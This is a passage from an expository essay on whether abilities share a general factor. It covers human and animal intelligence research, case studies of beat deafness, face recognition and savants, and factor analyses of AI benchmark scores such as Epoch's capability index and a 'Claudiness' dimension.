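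So these apes seem to have something like a general factor for non-social problems that doesn't extend to social ones. But we can't yet conclude that ape social abilities are all separate. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn points out that the sample was small and the tasks weren't designed to measure individual differences in apes. *EVApeCognition*, a public collection of 262 data sets from experiments in Leipzig, provides more data but covers only 81 apes.

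### The structure of human abilities

The evidence from people is far stronger. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and found a positive manifold in almost all of them. A meta-analysis cited by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues puts the general factor's average share of the variance at 45.9%, within the usual range of 40–60%. For ten equally correlated tests, that range corresponds to correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, well above the animal average.

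Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge), memory, visual and auditory perception, and speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than their general-factor loadings can explain because they also share a broad ability and a narrow one. A person with an average general score can therefore be much stronger in some abilities than in others.

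Researchers don't agree on which broad ability is closest to the general factor, and the answer depends on whether they examine broad abilities or individual tests. According to *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026), fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from the general factor, yet the individual tests with the highest general loadings tend to be tests of vocabulary and knowledge. A test's general loading is the general factor's effect on the broad ability multiplied by the broad ability's effect on the test. In an invented example, a reasoning puzzle might have a general loading of 1.0 × 0.65 = 0.65, and a vocabulary test 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The vocabulary test's loading is higher because one test can measure vocabulary well, while no single puzzle captures all of fluid reasoning.

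Brain size predicts the general score only modestly. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* puts the correlation between intelligence and brain size in people at around 0.3, so brain size accounts for about 9% of the variance. The correlation in rats came from a sample in which researchers had stunted some of the brains before birth with a toxin, so it provides little evidence about ordinary variation.

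### Why the tests correlate

**One underlying cause.** Spearman later compared his common function to mental energy. If a single cause produced all the correlations between tests, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that cause. For any four tests, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 would then have to equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4. Correlations in large human batteries don't fit this rule, which is why Carroll needed broad abilities as well. There could still be a single cause at the top of the hierarchy, above the broad abilities.

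**Overlapping samples of many small processes.** In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a single cause isn't necessary. Suppose that the mind has six independent processes, each varying between people with a variance of 1, and that a person's score on a test is the sum of the three processes it uses:

| Test | Processes used |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
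| D | 3, 5, 6 |

Each test has a variance of 3, and any two tests share exactly one process, so every correlation is 1/3. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, which is 50% of the variance. These correlations also fit Spearman's rule exactly. Yet no process affects more than two of the four tests, and the processes are unrelated.

The general score in this example is still meaningful. Adding a person's scores on A, B, C and D gives twice the sum of all six processes, so it measures how good the person's processes are on average. It would help predict performance on any new test that used some of them. But researchers looking for a single cause of the score in the brain would not find one.

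Franck Ramus, in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, applies Thomson's logic to biology. A gene usually affects several properties of the brain, and each property affects several abilities, so abilities should correlate positively even if the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in another commentary, add that random mutations usually do harm. A mutation that affects several abilities will tend to lower all of them, so Arden and Zietsch predict a general factor in most animal species, whether or not the animals have general intelligence. Ruben Arslan and colleagues support this kind of explanation by pointing out that people's cognitive scores also correlate with health and height, which we would not expect if the cause were purely mental.

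**Abilities that help each other grow.** Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model in 2006. Reading, for instance, builds vocabulary, and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. Their growth equation is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability *i*, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing at time *t*. The growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, given the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum Σⱼ runs over all the other abilities. The first term makes growth slow down as the ability approaches Kᵢ, and the second adds the help. Growth stops when:

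xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If a person has two abilities, each with a limit of 10, and each ability raises the other by 0.2 times its own level, both settle at 12.5. If another person has limits of 14 and 10, the abilities settle at 16.7 and 13.3. The second ability is higher than in the first person, although its limit is the same. If the two limits vary independently and with equal variance across a population, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.38.

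This model could also fit a link to scale. Burkart and colleagues note that bigger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to strengthen each other.

**Shared executive processes.** Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, builds on Thomson's. They propose that most tests need specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, plus some executive processes, which hold information in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Different tests use different mixtures of executive processes, so no single one is the general factor.

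Kovacs and Conway add that strength in one kind of process can't fully make up for weakness in another. In simplified form, the chance of solving a problem is the chance that the executive processes succeed multiplied by the chance that the specialised ones do. Someone with a 90% chance of success on the verbal and spatial parts but only 50% on the executive part would solve 45% of each kind of problem. Raising the executive figure to 90% would raise both results to 81%. This executive bottleneck causes scores on otherwise unrelated tests to rise and fall together.

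Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and the general factor, which fits this theory well. The high loadings of vocabulary tests on the general factor are harder to explain with it, since recalling what a word means takes little effort. The theory's defenders can say that people needed executive processes to learn the words. Sarraf and colleagues object to a similar explanation, that people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge, because direct evidence for it is limited.

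Correlations alone can't settle which account is right, as Thomson's example shows. Training experiments are more informative, because improving a real common cause should improve everything that depends on it. Working-memory training raised mice's general scores, mostly by improving their selective attention, which favours the executive account. The evidence in people is disputed, and Arslan and colleagues cite a review concluding that existing studies can't establish such broad effects. The accounts are also compatible, since shared genes, mutual help between abilities and executive bottlenecks could all operate at once. There is secure evidence that abilities correlate in people, and it is plausible that they do in many animals, but a common cause hasn't been proven in either.

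### Abilities the batteries leave out

Carroll's hierarchy includes a narrow ability to maintain and judge rhythm, under auditory perception. Standard intelligence tests don't measure it, so the familiar figure of 40–60% applies to batteries made up mainly of verbal, numerical, spatial, memory and speed tests. Researchers have separately and directly studied whether rhythm ability correlates with IQ in people.

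Animal batteries are narrower still. The mouse tasks mostly measure how quickly an animal learns to get food or avoid something unpleasant, and no one seems to have included beat keeping in a battery for any species. Parrots would be the obvious species to test, because some can keep a beat and others apparently can't. If those that keep a beat well also did better on memory and reasoning tasks, beat keeping might belong to a general factor in parrots.

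Even a strong general factor among individual parrots (*g*, in Burkart and colleagues' notation) would not imply one across species (*G*). Arden and Zietsch argue that the two may have unrelated causes. For example, harmful mutations might explain why some chimpanzees do better than others at everything, but not why chimpanzees as a species do better than lemurs.

Studies that mix individuals and species have mostly found neither *g* nor *G*. *A Modular Mind?* analysed 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found neither. Burkart and colleagues reply that there were too few animals per species to detect *g* and too few species to detect *G*, and that the species may have been too similar in general ability for differences in it to show. These objections are fair, but they leave open whether either factor exists.

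A battery may also measure different things in different species. In the 2010 analysis, physical and social tasks shared a factor in chimpanzees but had separate factors in children. A chimpanzee and a child could get the same total score for different reasons, so the total doesn't place them on a common scale.

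## Selective deficits and talents in people

A battery of tests shows how abilities correlate across a sample, but some people differ greatly from the usual pattern. Standard intelligence tests don't measure rhythm, so an intelligent person could be unable to clap along to a song and the tests wouldn't show it.

### A man who could not find the beat

*Born to dance but beat deaf* (Phillips-Silver, Toiviainen and colleagues, 2011) presented Mathieu as a new kind of case, which researchers now call beat deafness. Mathieu was an intelligent 23-year-old who had answered an advertisement for people with no rhythm. At concerts he had to watch his friends to clap when they did, although he had studied several instruments, taken Latin dance lessons and performed in a dance troupe.

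*So You Think You Can't Dance?* (2014), an account of the experiment for young readers, describes how Mathieu and 33 people with no rhythm problems bounced at the knees to a merengue song with two beats per second while a Nintendo Wii remote recorded their movements. The others bounced mostly at the tempo of the song. Mathieu's movements were spread over many rates, with almost none at two per second, so he did not even match the tempo. He also failed with pop, lounge, swing and Egyptian belly dance music, and succeeded only with a techno track that had a very simple beat.

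He could bounce to a metronome almost normally, so his legs were not the problem. He also usually failed to notice when a dancer in a video was out of time with the music. Phillips-Silver told Science News, in *A man lost in musical time*, that she suspected the condition was specific to music and quite rare.

Later experiments cast doubt on how specific Mathieu's beat deafness is. In *Losing the beat*, Palmer, Lidji and Peretz (2014) had Mathieu and a second beat-deaf person, Marjorie, tap along with a metronome that clicked every 500 milliseconds. The intervals between taps varied by 3.6% on average in 32 comparison participants, 5.9% in Mathieu and 11.8% in Marjorie. Even Mathieu's figure was nearly three standard deviations from the average. When the experimenters shifted the clicks or changed their tempo, the comparison group usually recovered within about four beats, but Mathieu and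 Marjorie never fully got back in time. Both still anticipated a steady click, tapping slightly ahead of it.

Without any sound to follow, Mathieu and Marjorie tapped about as regularly as some of the comparison group, so Palmer and colleagues concluded that their problem was in connecting sound to movement. But that test lasted only 30 seconds. In *Basic timekeeping deficit in the Beat-based Form of Congenital Amusia*, Tranchant and Peretz (2020) collected far more taps from eight other beat-deaf adults. Even in silence, these adults tapped less regularly than 14 comparison participants, with intervals that varied by about 7% instead of 5%. The difference was no longer significant when Tranchant and Peretz analysed only as much data as an earlier study had used. Six of the eight also failed to match a very fast metronome, at about 267 bpm, which everyone in the comparison group managed.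 In *Poor Synchronization to Musical Beat Generalizes to Speech*, Lagrois, Palmer and Peretz (2019) found that beat-deaf people were also worse at tapping along to spoken sentences.

Beat deafness therefore seems to be a general problem with precise timing that is most obvious in music. It is still much narrower than low general ability. Tranchant and Peretz's eight participants were all university students or recent graduates, and all scored normally on verbal working memory and non-verbal reasoning.

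### Perceiving a beat and moving to it

Mathieu had trouble both hearing the beat and moving to it. Other researchers have reported people with only one of these problems. Some can tap along to music but can't tell whether a metronome is in time with it, while others can tell but tap badly.

*Current conceptual challenges in the study of rhythm processing deficits* argues that some of these apparent separations come from the choice of test. In one common test, people try to spot an irregularity in a series of tones. They can do this without perceiving a beat, so a person who passes may still be beat deaf.

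The cut-off scores are also a problem. In one test, people decide whether a tune is a march or a waltz. Guessing would give an average score of 15 out of 30, and Tranchant and Peretz used a cut-off of 17. Six of their eight beat-deaf participants scored at or above it. Mathieu scored 20, which earlier researchers had counted as a failure.

In *Distinct Rhythmic Competencies Identified via Internet-Based Assessment*, Fiveash, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested 300 ordinary people online rather than relying on rare cases. The first principal component of three rhythm perception tests explained 49% of the variance, compared with a minimum of 33% if the tests were unrelated. This implies an average correlation of no more than about 0.23 and an effective dimensionality of 2.7 out of 3. A single score is therefore a poor summary even of rhythm perception, although the tests were short and measurement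 error must have lowered the correlations somewhat.

Fiveash and colleagues also found that perception and tapping were partly separate, and they identified a group of people who tapped well but perceived rhythm poorly. The grouping is weak evidence because a clustering procedure can divide even a continuous spread of scores into groups, but the low correlations are more convincing.

### Singing and moving to a beat

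If beat keeping grew out of vocal learning, as Patel proposes, people who sing accurately might also be better at keeping time. Dalla Bella, Berkowska and Sowiński (2015), in *Moving to the Beat and Singing are Linked in Humans*, asked 49 people, most without musical training, to imitate three familiar songs and tap to a metronome at 100 bpm. People who sang the intervals between notes more accurately also tapped closer to the clicks (r = 0.48, or 23% of the variance). The correlation fell to 0.38 after the researchers controlled for how unsteady each person's timing was while singing.

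However, the link appeared only when people sang the words, not when they sang "la". The researchers calculated these correlations only for the measures that had already shown a difference between good and poor singers, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. They also didn't measure IQ. Good singers might keep time better because both tasks use the same connection between hearing and movement, or because both benefit from a good memory and close attention.

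### The genetics of clapping in time

Genetic studies can help separate these possibilities. A genome-wide association study compares people's DNA at millions of places where it commonly varies, to find versions that are more common in people with a particular trait. *Genome-wide association study of musical beat synchronization demonstrates high polygenicity* (Niarchou, Gustavson and colleagues, 2022) compared the DNA of 606,825 customers of the company 23andMe, all of European ancestry, who had answered the question "Can you clap in time with a musical beat?" About 92% said yes.

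The researchers found 69 regions of the genome, or loci, where DNA differences were linked to whether people said they could keep a beat. Common variants together accounted for 13–16% of the variation in the underlying tendency to do so. The study found no single gene for rhythm, and most of the individual effects were tiny.

Asking people whether they can clap in time is a crude test, so Niarchou and colleagues checked it by having 542 other people tap to music. Those who said they could keep a beat tapped more regularly. On a seven-point version of the question, self-rating and tapping correlated at 0.40. Self-ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but they don't account for most of the differences in measured skill.

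A genetic correlation measures how much the DNA differences that affect one trait also affect another. Niarchou and colleagues compared beat keeping with 64 other traits and found 15 significant genetic correlations. The variants linked to beat keeping tended to be associated with faster mental processing, a stronger grip, a faster walking pace, better lung function, less insomnia and being an evening person. But the results hardly changed when the researchers removed the genetic effects associated with general cognitive ability and education.

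Alagöz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *The shared genetic architecture and evolution of human language and musical rhythm*, estimated the genetic correlation between beat keeping and non-verbal IQ at −0.004, with a standard error of 0.047. The correlation with dyslexia was −0.28, and 16 loci appeared to affect both dyslexia and poor rhythm. Beat keeping overlaps genetically with language and reading more than with general reasoning, which fits the idea of a link between hearing and movement.

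Newer studies add up the small effects of many variants into a *polygenic score* for each person. *Genome-wide investigation of prosody perception* (Scartozzi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with higher polygenic scores for beat keeping were better at hearing which syllable of a word is stressed, though the score accounted for only about 2% of the variance among 1,698 people. *Preschool musicality is associated with school-age communication abilities* (de Hoyos, Verhoef and colleagues, 2025) linked a similar score to musicality in young children, where it explained about 1% of the variance or less. *GWAS of Active Music Engagement Frequency* (January 2026) suggests that being good at keeping a beat may lead people to make music more often. Researchers can use these links to study shared biology, but the scores are almost useless for predicting one person's sense of rhythm.

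### Rhythm and IQ

Twin studies suggest a bigger role for general intelligence. For *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence* (2014), Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues tested about 10,500 Swedish twins on rhythm, melody, pitch and non-verbal reasoning. In the rhythm test, people heard two short sequences of tones and judged whether they were the same. Scores correlated with IQ at 0.29 in men and 0.28 in women.

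A correlation of that size means that IQ accounts for about 8% of the variance in rhythm scores. Some of the remaining 92% is measurement error. Correcting for this with the reliabilities that Mosing and colleagues report raises the correlation to about 0.35, which still leaves roughly 88% of the variance unexplained.

Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so researchers can estimate how much genes matter by comparing the two. Mosing and colleagues attributed 51% of the variance in rhythm scores to genes, and about half of that to genetic influences shared with IQ. This is consistent with the 8% overlap between rhythm and IQ scores. The shared influences account for 25% of the variance in rhythm and 32% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation they produce is √0.25 × √0.32, or 0.28, which is 8% when squared.

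The twin study is harder to reconcile with the near-zero genetic correlation that Alagöz and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Judging whether two sequences match requires holding the first in memory, while clapping to a song does not. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition*, a 2024 study, supports this explanation by showing that polygenic scores for cognitive performance, which are calculated from DNA, also predict musical discrimination.

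Beat keeping is also weakly related to IQ. In the 2013 paper *Individual Differences in Motor Timing*, people who tapped more accurately with a metronome tended to do better on a standard reasoning test, with a correlation of about 0.3. A yes-or-no question about clapping might miss a relationship this weak, especially if more intelligent people judge their own rhythm more harshly.

Attention may explain the link between timing and reasoning. *Motor timing training improves sustained attention performance but not fluid intelligence* reports a 2020 experiment in which practising timing helped people concentrate for longer but did not improve their reasoning. This result would be expected if timing and reasoning tests both require concentration but neither ability depends much on the other.

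### What a single case can prove

One well-tested person is enough to prove that one ability can be impaired while another is normal. The beat-deaf graduates, for example, reason normally but keep time badly. The researchers went looking for people with this problem, so these cases don't show that rhythm and reasoning are usually separate.

If rhythm and IQ are normally distributed and correlate at 0.28, about 28% of people two standard deviations below average in rhythm would have above-average IQs. If the correlation were 0.8, only about 0.4%, or one in 260, would. But even then, researchers advertising in a large city for people with no rhythm could expect to find an intelligent one eventually. A case like Mathieu's is therefore compatible with either a strong or a weak general factor, and researchers would need a representative sample to tell which it is.

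A single dissociation may also just reflect a difference in difficulty between tasks. Mathieu could follow a metronome but not most songs, and songs are harder for almost everyone. *Individual differences of limitation to extract beat from Kuramoto coupled oscillators* cites an experiment in which about 16% of young adults were poor at tapping to music, and most of them managed a metronome. One slightly imprecise timekeeper in the brain could explain both groups. The three people with rhythm problems that Launay, Grube and Stewart (2014) studied in *Dysrhythmia* had the same pattern, so their cases don't settle the question. Someone who could follow songs but not a metronome would be much better evidence of two abilities.

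Difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap between Mathieu's rhythm and his intelligence, since most people find clapping along to a song easier than a reasoning puzzle. It also can't explain the gap between rhythm and pitch, because either can be impaired without the other. Tranchant and Peretz's eight participants had normal scores on tests of melody. According to The Psychologist, Phillips-Silver and her colleagues found the reverse in people who are deaf to differences in pitch but can perceive a beat. When they retested one of these people a few months later, she danced in time as well as the comparison group. This double dissociation means that even musical ability has to be described with at least two scores, one for rhythm and one for pitch.

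### Recognising faces

Face recognition is a stronger example of a separate ability, because researchers have studied it in large samples as well as in unusual cases. Some people with normal eyesight and intelligence can't recognise close relatives by their faces, while "super-recognisers" can pick out someone they met briefly years ago. Face and object recognition also show a double dissociation. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described C.K., a man who, after a head injury, could recognise faces normally but had great difficulty recognising everyday objects.

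In 2010 Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues gave twins a test in which they learned six faces and then had to pick them out from similar ones in new poses and lighting. Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, which points to a large genetic influence. But in a wider sample, face scores correlated at only 0.26 with memory for abstract art and 0.17 with memory for pairs of words. These results show that face recognition is distinct from other kinds of memory, though neither comparison test measures general intelligence.

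In 2015, Nicholas Shakeshaft and Robert Plomin tested about 2,000 British twins aged 18 and 19 on face recognition, object recognition and general cognitive ability. They estimated the heritability of face recognition at 61%, and most of the genetic influence was not shared with the other abilities. Mosing and colleagues found less separation for rhythm, where about half of the genetic influence was shared with IQ. Face recognition isn't completely separate from general ability, though, as Gilles Gignac and colleagues reported a moderate correlation between face memory and general intelligence in 2016.

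### Savant skills

A savant is someone with a skill far above their general level of ability, such as naming the day of the week for any date. Many savants are autistic. In 1985 John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor described a young autistic man with a low IQ who memorised a piano piece by Grieg almost perfectly in 12 minutes. He did much worse with a piece by Bartók that did not follow the familiar rules of harmony. His memory seems to have depended on detailed knowledge of how conventional music works rather than on a perfect memory for sound.

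Savants show that someone can reach a very high level in one area without a high IQ. They are weaker evidence that the skill relies on separate machinery, because many savants practise a great deal, and few people with average IQs spend years memorising calendars. Their skills are also not completely independent of general ability. In 2009 Patricia Howlin and colleagues studied 137 autistic people and found that 39 had an outstanding skill, according to their parents or cognitive tests. Nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 met the criteria for a savant skill.

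## Statistical studies of AI benchmark scores

Researchers can study AI models much as they study people or mice, by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Scores on different benchmarks almost always correlate positively across models. Estimates of how much of the variance in scores a single factor explains range from about 50% to more than 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in the models, benchmarks and statistical methods used.

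### Models as test-takers

Psychologists who test a few hundred people hope that the sample represents a larger population. It is unclear what population a set of AI models could represent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models in use change much faster than human populations do. On public leaderboards, users can also submit slightly altered copies of existing models, so the entries may not all be independent.

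Time is a bigger problem, because developers keep improving their models, which can make scores on unrelated skills correlate. In an invented example, scores on two tests don't correlate among models released on the same day. Same-day scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on each test, and both averages rise steadily by 20 points a year. The two tests then correlate at 0.84 across models released evenly over four years, but at only 0.25 across models released evenly over one year.

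The research organisation Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in coding is nearly as good a guide to its rank in maths as to its rank on another coding test. But Epoch warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these figures. One benchmark has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings are more likely to differ between tests. Some of the correlations also come from as few as five models.

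Shared training text and tuning to well-known benchmarks can also raise the correlations between scores. Tuning to a single benchmark lowers them because it raises that score without raising the others.

Finally, most of these tables have large gaps. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill fewer than half the cells. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and developers rarely run new models on old benchmarks. The studies below handle the gaps by dropping the incomplete models, estimating the missing scores, or fitting a formula to whatever scores exist.

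### The first studies

The early studies covered models that are now obsolete, but they show how researchers can reach opposite conclusions from similar data.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic" and identified three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. The sample had barely more models than tasks, and the statistical fit was poor (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum). However, a second method, better suited to small samples, also produced three factors.

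Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on the factor for predicting text (r = −0.50). The lower text-prediction scores make sense, because instruction tuning moves a model away from its original task. A single capability score can't show that a change improved one skill and worsened another.

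Also in 2023, Ilić reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance and correlated at about 0.5 with model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) published a fuller analysis in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. They then chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from Carroll's hierarchy of human intelligence.

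The best-fitting structure had one general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The four abilities did not emerge from the data. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people. Part of the difference is due to measurement error, which is smaller for AI models because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

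One of the two main reasons these studies disagree is statistical method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which spreads whatever the tests share across several factors, as in the dispute over chimpanzees. Their 27 tests had an average correlation of 0.56, so an unrotated first component would explain at least 58% of the variance, and they could have extracted a strong general factor too. Ilić and Gignac used a model that includes a general factor from the start.

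The other reason is the choice of tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Three of their knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so those tests measured practically the same thing. Burnell and colleagues included direct tests of next-word prediction, which formed one of their three factors. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their set of tests was narrow and chose not to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because none of the tests was spatial.

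Larger models tended to score higher in both studies. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, though most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension but only about 0.5 with reasoning and text prediction. These correlations are higher than the one between brain size and intelligence in people, which is about 0.3. They support a moderate version of the scale claim for the models of the time, but model size leaves most of the variation in reasoning unexplained.

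### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch now publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula behind it:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from near 0% to near 100%.

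The paper estimates the original GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at high reasoning effort, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. With the same slope but a difficulty of 3.5, it predicts 0.3% and 7%. The second benchmark hardly separates the two models, even though the gap in capability is the same. The formula can therefore account for benchmarks that are too hard or too easy, which distort ordinary correlations.

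The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The method can compare two models that share no benchmarks if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. Because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, the zero point is arbitrary. The units are also arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

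The ECI is a useful summary, but it can't be evidence that capability has one dimension, because its formula gives each model a single capability score. Even a good fit could come from developers improving many separate skills together. Patterns in the formula's errors are a better test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If the errors were only noise, they would not vary with the company that made the model.

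The mix of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale, so a model can score 160 for maths and 155 overall.

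### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI, done to look for dimensions beyond the general one. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It replaces each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, weighted towards the closest.

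The first component explained about half the variance, and all the weights Epoch lists for it are positive. The largest belong to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.30), and Aider polyglot, a programming test (0.29). The second component has both positive and negative weights. The seven largest are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
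| OSUniverse | Using a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at practical computer tasks than at vision and very hard maths, relative to its general level. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 had one of the lowest scores even though it was one of the most capable models in the data.

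Epoch checked the components with a *parallel analysis*, which compares each one with the components of random tables of the same size. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second, Claudiness, was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. This evidence for Claudiness is weak on its own. Claudiness is more believable because Claude also scores higher than the ECI formula predicts on coding and lower on images, but both analyses use essentially the same scores, so this isn't independent confirmation.

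Estimating the missing scores could also have affected the result. If a Claude model has no score on a benchmark and its nearest neighbours are other Claude models, the method will make Claude models look more alike than the measured scores alone would. It could also strengthen the general component by making the missing scores consistent with the existing ones.

Twelve benchmarks account for about 80% of the weight in the first, general component, and only one of them, FrontierMath Tier 4, appears in the table above. This component therefore depends little on the tests of computer use and of image and video understanding that distinguish these companies' models. These tests resemble test D in the worked example at the start, although here the separation is only partial.

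### Removing the effect of time

Krakauer tried to find out how much of the general factor comes from mixing old and new models. The main analysis uses 19 models' scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (short programming tasks), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition problems).

For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the correlations between benchmarks were all still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explains only part of the general factor. Models that are unusually good at maths for their release date also tend to be unusually good at programming.

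Krakauer also analysed models from separate periods, and argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise:

| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| All | 4 (without GPQA Diamond) | 22 | 93% |
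| September 2024 onwards | 4 (without GPQA Diamond) | 4 | 64% |
| All | 6 (with MMLU-Pro) | 9 | 62% |

The 64% figure is the most striking evidence of a fall, but it comes from only four models. With random scores for four models on four unrelated tests, the first component would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average. So this result can't show either that a general factor exists among the later models or that it has weakened. Krakauer calls the result descriptive and does not claim statistical significance.

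The fall from 92% to 77% is better evidence, since both figures are well above chance, but each period includes only seven models. Krakauer attributes the change to real differences in how companies built their models. Another possible explanation is that the later models differed less in general capability. If the spread of general capability halves while the variation specific to each test stays the same, a first component that explained 92% of the variance will explain only 75%. The later period was half as long, so a narrower spread is plausible.

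The first component's share of the variance shows little sign of falling in the full set of models. It stayed above 90% as Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark table in order of release. The paper also states that effective dimensionality on the five benchmarks rose to 1.9, but its own eigenvalues give 1.23. Krakauer tested for a second factor in seven sets of models and never found one larger than chance might produce.

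Krakauer also reports that after removing the general component, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But removing the component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its general level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

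The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. This may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine problem-solving. It could also be a ceiling effect. Once most models get nearly everything right on GSM8K, only harder benchmarks can measure further progress.

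The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Adding MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reduced the first component's share to 62%, though only nine models had all six scores. Scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Hard knowledge questions and programming may require different abilities, or the low correlation may be due to chance in such a small sample.

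### Removing the effect of size

Kearns used a much larger sample of 4,395 open models, all tested on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include following logical arguments, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted the scores on each task for the models' number of parameters.

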